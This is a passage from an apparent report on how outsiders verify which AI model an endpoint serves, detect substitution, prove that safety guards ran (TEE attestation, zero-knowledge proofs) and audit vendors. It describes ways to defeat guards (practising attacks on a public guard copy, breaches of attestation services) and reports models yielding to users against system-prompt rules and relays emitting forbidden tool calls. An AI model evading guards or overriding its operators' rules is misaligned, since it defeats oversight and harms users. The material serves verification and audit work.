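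The tester also has less control in an app. She usually can't set the randomness of the answers or see which version of the model an account gets, and vendors sometimes test different versions on different users. Wang and colleagues couldn't switch off web search in Gemini, so they added a sentence asking it not to search.

A reasonable compromise is to run the full test through the API and a sample of the same cases in the app. If the tester runs 200 cases both ways and the outcomes differ on 10% of them, the 90% interval for the gap extends about 3.7 points either way (1.645 × √(0.10 ÷ 200)). A sample this size would easily reveal a 19-point gap, like the one Wang and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, but not a 2-point gap. If the two routes clearly differ, only the app result applies to the woman.

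### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Even though the hospital doesn't need the app, it needs to know that an endpoint serves the model it tested. Many companies serve the same downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama. They can cut costs by compressing a model or sending some requests to a cheaper one, and the answers may still look plausible.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this question as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. She needs several answers to each prompt because the test compares the distributions of answers.

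Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). The tester averages this count over pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculates:

distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint match in 14, and one from each match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0. To see whether 8 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a distance of 8 or more, she concludes that the endpoint differs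 from her copy.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models about 77% of the time. It was much less able to distinguish a model stored with 32-bit numbers from the same model stored with 16-bit numbers. Since companies commonly use both, the researchers accepted either as a match.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that deviated from those of the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the outputs of one were about as far from the genuine Llama model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, who co-wrote it, is a co-founder of Together AI.

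These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about any of these companies today. A deviation also doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because compression, a watermark or a faulty setting can also cause one. It doesn't show that the answers are worse, either. On a coding test, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. If the hospital's endpoint fails this test, the hospital still has to rerun its own orders to find out whether the catering rule is affected.

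The test's main limitation is that it needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can't have for a closed model such as Claude. The hospital can instead use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the trusted set. The test can then detect a change since the hospital collected those answers, but not whether the endpoint served the right model to begin with.

### Identifying a model from single words

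Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found a cheaper clue to a model's identity. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models give some numbers more often than others. In 30 tries each, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner combined ten questions of this kind, on topics including numbers, letters, colours and cities, in four languages. The frequencies of the answers form a fingerprint, which a tester can compare with one from a trusted endpoint.

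Bruckner fingerprinted 165 models for less than $35 in total. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the error rate was 7.3%, meaning the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A smaller check, using 240 one-word answers (15 for each of 16 combinations), had an error rate of 9.5% and costs a few cents at most.

Such error rates are low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. If 5 of 100 endpoints served the wrong model, a method with a 7.3% error rate would flag four or five of them, along with about seven that served the right one, so most flags would be false. Bruckner describes the anomalies he found as statistical deviations that may have harmless causes. In ten of the 34 cases where he could compare two companies serving the same model, their fingerprints were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different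 models.

The method doesn't work for models that always reason before they answer, because a fingerprint has to capture the model's immediate reply. Bruckner excluded such models, so a buyer can't assume the method works for a current reasoning model. The method would also struggle to detect a company that swaps the model for only one request in ten, because that can change the frequency of any answer by at most 10 percentage points, which is hard to see in 15 answers. The trusted fingerprint also has to be recent, because models change.

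### Finding a few substituted answers

A company can save money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model and answering the rest with the model it claims to use. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of substitution. Detection is difficult because honest companies also alter a model's answers when they change randomness settings, discourage repetition or add a system prompt. These changes tend to affect every answer, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write.

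The tester first runs the claimed model on her own computer and has it calculate how likely it would have been to write each answer. The less likely a token, the higher its surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of its probability. For each answer, she calculates:

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) ÷ expected spread

An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually have a z near 0. Next, she looks for the randomness setting that brings the batch's scores closest to 0 on average. This removes most of the effect of the company's own settings. Finally, she counts the answers with a z above 3. Mei and colleagues generated honest answers under 16 to 19 settings to find out how many answers with a z above 3 an honest endpoint might produce. For one of their test models, they flagged an endpoint if more than 5 of its 200 long answers had a z above 3.

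The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two models with downloadable weights. They had set a 10% limit on the false alarm rate, and no endpoint's rate exceeded 6.9%. They considered the endpoints honest because of how the companies described them and because each one obeyed the randomness setting in a short check, but nobody had proved that the endpoints served the right model.

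To measure detection, Mei and colleagues replaced about 10% of the claimed model's answers with real answers from cheaper models. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. With 400 requests, it did so at least 96% of the time in 12 of them. They also adapted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest settings. With 200 requests, the adapted test detected none of the substitutions they tried it on.

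Substitutes closely related to the claimed model are harder to detect. When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, replaced 10% of the short answers, the test detected the substitution 33% or 42% of the time, depending on which company served the model. It never detected the substitution in long answers from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. This is a serious gap because an older release of the same model is an obvious choice for a company that wants to avoid detection.

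The test can also flag an endpoint that serves the right model. One company openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint 79% of the time for short answers and 99% for long ones. The hospital might want to know about such a prompt anyway, since it could affect how the model follows the catering rule.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of one check | What it can miss |
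|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy, or earlier answers from the same endpoint | Less than $1 in 2024 | Slight changes in numerical precision |
| Bruckner | A recent fingerprint from a trusted endpoint | A few cents at most | Occasional substitution; can't handle models that always reason first |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights and a GPU (a chip for running models) | Up to $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on the GPU | Close relatives of the model; can't handle closed models |

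None of these methods tests safeguards. An endpoint can pass all three and still include diagnoses in catering orders, because the genuine model also does this.

### The same name for a different system

A system can also change without anyone substituting a model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a model's name refers to whatever combination of weights, system prompts, filters, search tools, settings and hardware the vendor is using at that moment. Vendors update these parts at different times, often for good reasons such as fixing a safety problem, and may leave the name unchanged.

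Suppose the hospital found in March that a model kept the catering rule in 95% of orders. To rely on this in June, it has to assume that some system kept the rule 95% of the time in March, and that the same name still refers to that system. Ristea and Mavroudis call a result "unbound" if nobody can check the second assumption. The March result may be correct, but the hospital can't tell whether it applies to the system it is using. If a second test in June gives 88%, the hospital also can't tell whether the first test was wrong, the two tests differed, or the system changed.

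Testers of ordinary software can use version numbers and hashes, like the ones MacPaw uses to check exported memories, to identify exactly which program a safety report covers. Users can't check a hosted model by hashing it because they don't have its files.

OpenAI has offered a partial substitute. Some API responses include a code called `system_fingerprint`, which is meant to identify the set-up that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 69,600 times between March and May 2026, divided equally between six OpenAI model names. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to fix the version. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of any name's responses.

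This rules out the code as a way to recognise a tested system, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed that often. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code depends on, and two servers with different software could follow the catering rule equally well. OpenAI has also marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

Other studies do show changes in behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with another team's August results for the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as intense as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the change. The GPT-5 endpoint's name ended in "latest", so users had some reason to expect updates. In *Opaque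 Epistemic Mediation*, the default version of Grok on the social network X went from strongly endorsing pseudo-science to almost never doing so within three months. The API's score didn't change, so someone who monitored only the API would have missed this.

Outside testers can detect many such changes by comparing answers over time, but Ristea and Mavroudis warn that this doesn't work against a vendor who knows the test questions and adjusts the new system to give the old answers. Hardware that signs a record of which program ran would provide stronger evidence, if the vendor agreed to use it.

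### Resellers that relay requests

A relay is a company that passes customers' requests on to other vendors' models, often at a lower price. It can read and change everything it passes on. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API.

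Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed significantly from the official API on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample wasn't random. In the worst case, a relay answered 41% of the questions for Claude Opus 5 correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. The relay may have used another model, but hidden instructions or different settings could also lower the score.

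A relay that passed this test could still be substituting a cheaper model. When the researchers replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When they replaced half, the detection rate was 78%.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine differed from the official API both times, 19 never did, and seven differed in only one test. Some of those seven were borderline cases that may have changed by chance, and the researchers didn't measure how often the official API would appear to differ from itself. But one relay went from slightly above the official score for GPT-6 Astra to 25 points below it. Some of its later answers described past events as still to come, which suggests that an older model may have handled part of the traffic. A hospital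 that approved this relay after the first test would have been relying on an outdated result within three weeks.

Four relays returned tool calls, which are requests to run a program or use another service, even though the researchers had told the model not to use tools. All of these calls came in the first round, and the official APIs never returned any. The hospital's software should therefore block forbidden tool calls itself instead of trusting the relay to pass on the instruction.

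Some relays also reported far more input than the researchers had sent. For one question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three relays reported more than 4,400. A long hidden system prompt would explain this, but so would a different way of counting tokens. If there was a hidden prompt, the hospital's rule would compete with instructions that nobody at the hospital had seen. Counting the input tokens for a fixed question takes seconds, so the hospital can do it before any longer test.

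### A routine for retesting

The hospital can run a small fixed set of orders every day and repeat the full test when the results change. Running the full test every day would cost too much, and running it once a year could leave a change unnoticed for months.

Suppose the hospital picks 100 orders from the full test, including some that the model barely gets right, since these are likely to fail first. It runs them daily for two weeks and finds that the model breaks the rule in about 5 of the 100 each day. This number will vary, so the hospital needs to decide in advance how many failures should trigger the full test. At the usual 5% significance level, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. If it waits for 12 or more failures in a day, it can expect one or two a year.

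If the failure rate rose to 15%, this trigger would go off on the first day about 84% of the time, but for a rise to 10% it would do so only 30% of the time. The hospital should therefore also count failures by week. It would normally expect about 35 in 700 orders, and a weekly trigger of 55 would catch a rise to 10% about 97% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the change affects the orders in the daily set. If a model starts naming diagnoses only in orders for infant formula, a set that contains only lunches will not detect the change.

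The hospital should also run the full test whenever the vendor announces an update, the hospital edits its system prompt, the token count for a fixed question changes, or an identity test shows that the answers have shifted. It should collect the trusted answers for the identity test over several days, so that ordinary differences between servers don't set off an alarm. Even if nothing has happened, it should run the full test every few months and include new orders each time, because a system that recognises the old ones could keep passing them.

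A trigger can also go off because the judge has changed. If the judge is a hosted model, its vendor may update it too. The hospital can check this by saving 100 old responses with their verdicts and having the judge mark them again. If the verdicts change, the problem is at least partly in the judge. If they stay the same, the hospital can run the full test and compare the results with the previous ones order by order.

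If the hospital uses a relay, it should run the same orders through the official API on the same day, as Wu and colleagues did in their second round. If both results get worse, the vendor has probably changed the model. If only the relay's result gets worse, the relay is the more likely cause.

Each result should include the date, the exact model name, the access route, the settings and the type of account. When a trigger goes off, the hospital can use the date of the last normal run to work out which catering orders to recheck by hand.

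The woman can't run 100 test requests a day, and if she ran only three, she would usually miss that the assistant had begun to overlook her allergy in one request out of ten. Repeated tests in her own account could also change what the assistant remembers about her. A consumer organisation could run these tests daily for her from separate accounts, with the same app and subscription type, and warn users when the results change.

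## Proving that a safeguard ran

A behavioural test covers only the cases it includes, even if the hospital repeats it every day. Suppose the hospital buys a finished catering assistant from an outside developer, who promises that a guard model reads every order before it goes to the caterer. Most orders contain no diagnosis, so they look the same whether or not the guard has read them. The developer could switch the guard off after the hospital's tests to save money, and the hospital would find out only if a diagnosis got through and somebody noticed.

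Proof of execution shows that a known program processed a particular output. It would give the hospital evidence about every order instead of a sample. This evidence would show that the guard had processed the order, but not that the guard's verdict was right.

### How attestation works

The cheapest proofs rely on hardware. Some processors can set aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. An attestation is a statement, signed by this hardware, about which program ran in the sealed area and on what data. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to show that a guard ran:

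1. The developer publishes the guard's code, together with a wrapper program that all the assistant's inputs and outputs pass through.
2. The hardware loads this program and calculates its hash, called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private parts of the assistant, such as its system prompt. The measurement doesn't cover them, so they stay secret.
4. A user sends a message. The program runs the assistant and the guard, and produces a response.
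5. The program hashes the message and the response together. The hardware signs this hash and the measurement with a key that the developer can't reach.
6. The user checks the signature against the hardware maker's public key, the measurement against one she calculates from the published code, and the other hash against the message she sent and the response she got.

A developer who alters one line of the guard changes the measurement, and editing the response afterwards changes the hash that covers the response. The system can also leave the user's message out of that hash. The user would then know that the guard had handled the response, but not that the response answered her message.

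### A working system and its price

Jin and colleagues built their system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. GPT-5.1 wrote the responses, and the wrapper ran in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The researchers tried two guards. Llama Guard 3 classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a response and checks them with a web search. Anyone chatting with the agent could ask it for an attestation.

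They then acted as a dishonest developer, changing a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's checks caught all 210 changes. This is good evidence that the software does the checks correctly, but none of the trials involved trying to break the hardware or fool the guard.

The TEE slowed down every part of the process, mainly because of encryption and the way it routes network traffic:

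| Average time | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a response (safety test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a response (fact test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34%, although a plain average of these four figures is 30%. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. With Llama Guard, a user would wait about one second longer for a response.

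Hosting the program in a TEE cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 it cost without one. The TEE needs a larger machine because it has to hold the program and all its dependencies in memory. This raises the monthly cost from about $7.50 to about $138, a small increase for a hospital but one that might matter to someone running a free chatbot.

### What the proof leaves out

In the same experiment, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe items, and 41% of its alarms were false. A response it wrongly passed would still come with a valid attestation.

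The program ran inside the TEE but called Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 through outside APIs, so the attestation covers the code that sent the requests and handled the replies, not the models. The program can verify that it has reached the genuine API but not which model answers, and some endpoints and relays have served something other than the model they advertised. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these APIs.

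The private part of the assistant is another gap. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the assistant run commands inside the TEE, the assistant could bypass the guard without changing the measurement. The paper suggests letting developers add only prompts to the private part, not executable code.

A malicious developer can also defeat the guard without bypassing it. The guard's code is public, so the developer can practise on a private copy until an attack works. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives its users false advice and still presents a valid proof.

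### Proving that the model in use passed a test

Attestation can also tie a response to a test result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when the vendor and the auditor don't trust each other. The vendor sends its encrypted model to a TEE and the auditor sends the encrypted test, so neither sees what the other sent. The TEE runs the test, then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. The signed statement goes into a public log.

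When a customer later uses the model, another TEE compares the hash of the loaded model with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each response comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result. The hospital could use its own catering orders as the test without showing them to the vendor, so the vendor couldn't train a model to pass it.

The vendor may also compress a model inside the TEE, have the compressed copy audited, and serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. This is a weak point because compression can change many individual answers even when the average score stays the same, as Singh found. The hospital should insist that the audited model and the served model have the same hash.

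The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, compressed to fit in a TEE that had no access to a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The paper's introduction says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the results table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without a TEE relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support TEEs.

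Every new version of the model needs a new audit. A proof that a safeguard ran avoids this, because the safeguard can stay the same when the model changes.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A vendor first publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The vendor can then prove that a model with those weights produced a given output. The user relies on cryptography and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

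*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test results. A vendor proves that its model produced each answer in a test and bundles the proofs, so outsiders can confirm the score without seeing the weights. At the time, proving a single inference from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

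South and colleagues proposed "predict, then prove" to avoid holding up every answer. The vendor answers at once and supplies the proof later, perhaps only when a customer challenges the answer. If a vendor secretly used another model for 5% of its responses, 59 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95^59). Late proofs suit audits, but the hospital may learn that the guard never ran only after the caterer has received the diagnosis.

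Proofs of inference are now feasible for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one inference with Llama 2 7B, which has 28,000 times as many parameters as the model South and colleagues used. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU.

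*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead of proving at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary computer checks it in about 17 seconds. Anthropic had a computer check the mathematics of the protocol but doesn't promise that the paper, the checked mathematics and the running code all match.

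Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve competes with Solberg's own system, Sable, which proves every token, including any random choices and the point where the reply stops. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and a customer could work out the model's weights after about 19,000 proofs, so for now it suits only models whose weights are public.

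Both systems' proofs also apply to a modified model that calculates with whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the hospital wants proofs, it therefore has to use the modified model and run its behavioural tests on it.

A guard with public weights would fit Sable's limits if it was built on a Qwen model that Sable supports. If each order cost as much to prove as a 4,096-token request, proving the guard's verdicts on 1,000 orders a day would cost about $64 a day. Checking each day's proofs would take one processor core a little over five hours. The proofs would show that the guard had returned "block", but the hospital would still need an attested wrapper to show that the ordering software had then stopped the order.

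Vendors could save money by proving only random samples of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes this for the models vendors already run, without converting them to whole numbers. At the default setting, a vendor could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. That is far too much for the hospital, because one token is enough to name a disease. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

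| Method | What it shows | What the user must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The published guard program handled this response | The hardware maker and any outside APIs | About a third more waiting; 18.5 times the hourly hosting price |
| Attestable audits | This response came from the model with this test result | The hardware maker | About 48 times the price of GPU inference |
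| FlashProve | A model with secret, committed weights produced the checked token | The cryptography and the checking software | 72–94 times the normal GPU time |
| Sable | A model with committed weights produced the whole reply | The cryptography and the checking software | 41–50 times the normal computing time |

All four proofs can be valid for an order that names a diagnosis.

### The same proof from rival vendors

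The hospital can compare attestations from two vendors only if both run the same published guard program. Even then, the measurements may differ because they also cover the firmware and basic software that the TEE starts from. Identical guard code would have different measurements on Amazon's and Intel's hardware. Somebody would have to publish a list of accepted measurements for each type of hardware, rebuild the programs from source to confirm the measurements, and remove any version found to be flawed.

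The hospital can avoid most of this by running its own wrapper, as Jin and colleagues did, and calling each vendor's model through its API. If the published code contains both vendors' API addresses from the start, the same measurement covers orders written by either model. This works whatever chips the vendors use, but it proves nothing about the filters inside the vendors' systems.

Vendors would have to attest to those filters themselves, on their own hardware. Song objects that this ties the proof to particular GPUs and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It also requires trusting the hardware maker's keys and firmware, and researchers have broken TEEs before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several makers' hardware, so each user can choose which maker to trust. But every TEE then receives a copy of the secret model and test, so a flaw in any one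 could leak both.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the chip, but each vendor would have to publish a commitment to its weights, and the proof software would have to support that vendor's type of model. A separate guard model would need its own commitment and proof.

Large vendors are starting to offer some of the necessary hardware protection, though for privacy rather than to prove that a safeguard ran. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI began testing "Private Inference" with a small group of customers on 25 November. The service isolates customers' data while the model runs and offers controls that they can verify. A companion service runs automated safety checks without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Customers who want evidence that a particular check ran on their request would need an attestation that covers the checking program too.

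### What could be proved about user context

Proving that a program ran is easier than proving that a model took a fact into account. For the woman with the peanut allergy, an attestation could show that a published memory program ran, found the line "severe peanut allergy" and put it in the prompt. The attestation would still be valid if the model then suggested chicken satay.

No separate program takes the allergy into account, so the hardware has nothing to measure. An attestable audit could come close to proving that the model considers the allergy. It could run the paired test inside a TEE, sign the result (say, 92 warnings with the allergy and 30 without), and tie that result to the model that answers her. She would know that the vendor hadn't invented the figures or switched models, but the test would still cover only 100 requests.

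Proof is more practical for her instruction to ask before giving health details to any shop, because ordinary software can enforce it. A program could hold back every form the assistant tries to submit until she presses a button, and an attestation could show that the form passed through this program. If the program held back only forms with health details, it would need a guard model to recognise them, which would miss some. Holding back every form avoids those errors, but she would also have to approve forms that contain only her delivery address.

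To check an attestation, the woman needs the exact text that went into the hash, including any stored memories the assistant added to her message. Song's design removes the need to see those additions, because the vendor commits to its hidden prompts and to the state it carries between turns, and the proof covers both without revealing them. But the largest model for which Song reports a complete proof of this kind is far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants.

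Memory is the other obstacle. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each session starts with blank memory and has no permanent storage, so that nothing from one person's conversation can leak into another's. Every session would have to start by loading the record of her allergy from outside, for example from a store she controls, like the one Shah and colleagues proposed for moving between vendors.

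### Whether these proofs mislead people

Few users will read a guard's source code or look up its error rate. If an assistant displays a badge for a cryptographically verified guardrail, many users will probably assume that the assistant is safe. A dishonest developer could exploit that trust by running the guard as promised and learning how to get past it.

Services that already sell attestation show how much can go wrong even without a dishonest developer. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several problems that came to light in November 2026. These services use TEEs to keep prompts private, but proving that a guard ran would use the same mechanism. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked and the attestation correctly identified the program, but an attacker exploited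 a flaw in that program to run malicious code inside the TEE.

Volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI's code before the attack noted as early as August that some control functions needed no password, but they missed the two steps the attacker later used. Four volunteer reviews of a third service, Venice, including one by Miller, did not find that the company's own server could substitute an encryption key and read the answers. A user who checks a measurement against published code is therefore relying on someone else to have read that code carefully.

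Jin and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", and warn that a valid proof can lead people to trust an unsafe agent. They propose that users demand proofs only for guards that count as best practice. Researchers and the wider community would decide which guards qualify, using shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks, and casual users would rely on their judgement. Jin and colleagues also argue that honest developers need a way to distinguish themselves in a market where anyone can claim to run a guard.

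This reply is reasonable, but it depends on thorough reviewers. South and colleagues note the same limit for test results, writing that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The value of a proof also depends on who presents it. Suppose an assistant would produce 100 unsafe responses without a guard. If the guard catches 54% of them, 46 reach users. Valid proofs from an honest developer let users rule out that the guard was off and all 100 got through. But if the developer has learned to fool the guard, all 100 may get through with valid proofs attached.

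A badge should therefore show the guard's catch rate and false-alarm rate beside the proof. An attestable audit could measure both rates by running the guard on examples the developer has never seen. The auditor would have to replace those examples regularly and include new attacks, since the developer can keep practising attacks on a copy of the guard.

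## Who can run the tests, how results can mislead, and what the law requires

An attestation needs the vendor's cooperation, and so do many simpler tests. The more the vendor lets an outsider see, the more the outsider can establish about the woman's allergy or the hospital's catering rule.

### Four levels of access

Anyone can test the public app with an account, or pay to test a model through its API. A vendor can also give chosen researchers access that it doesn't sell, such as a model without its usual filters or a record of which memories reached the model. Inspectors inside the company could read its code and logs and interview its staff.

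| Access | Arrival | Honouring | Likeness | Outside proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Partly, because the memory panel may not show everything | Yes, with a paired test | Yes, for whole products | Only of visible behaviour |
| API | No, because it bypasses the app's memory | Only for facts and rules in the prompt | Only for models | Visible behaviour, plus clues to which model answered |
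| Vendor-granted research access | Yes, if it includes memory records | Yes, often with the cause of a failure | Only if every vendor grants the same | Only if the vendor's records are true |
| Inspection inside the company | Yes, including hidden copies | Yes | Only with an inspection at each vendor | The strongest, for the period inspected |

The app is the best place to compare what two vendors' customers get. Deeper access mainly helps explain a failure, for example by showing whether the model received the allergy information.

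Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far readers can trust an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So for now, even if auditors inspected the vendor from the inside, the woman would still have to rely partly on the vendor's honesty.

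The hospital can also invite an inspector to review its own organisation without any vendor's permission. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for this kind of review in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It includes a table of responsibilities, interview questions for each group, a rubric of good practice, and a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts about it. At the hospital, such a review might find that nobody is responsible for updating the policy file when the kitchen adds an order form, which no set of test orders would reveal. Evidence for the method is still limited, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to a better system.

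AI vendors are expanding access for some outside testers and reportedly restricting it for others. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence. But the UK government's AI Security Institute reportedly won't get to test the two companies' new models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026) describes talks about the companies controlling safety reports, which evaluators see as a risk to independent testing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards could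 make results easier to compare, but the companies being tested would write them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival vendors have the skill to test each other, and they have done so once. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the products people were using.

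Neither company's models came out ahead throughout:

| OpenAI's tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the system prompt when a user pushes against it | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a safeguard) | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Not inventing facts | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
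| Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

The hospital's catering rule most resembles the test in which a user pushes against the system prompt. OpenAI's testers found the conversations for this test by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same messages to the other models. That favours Claude, because the testers hadn't looked for its weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns against sweeping conclusions. Even with this advantage, both Claude models sometimes gave way when a user repeated a demand, as a hurried nurse might. A fairer test would collect the same number of attacks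 against each vendor's model and give all of them to every model.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles: a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning has created evidence against itself, and a tester could use the answers to train its own model. Both explanations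 are plausible but unconfirmed.

### Why a pass can mislead

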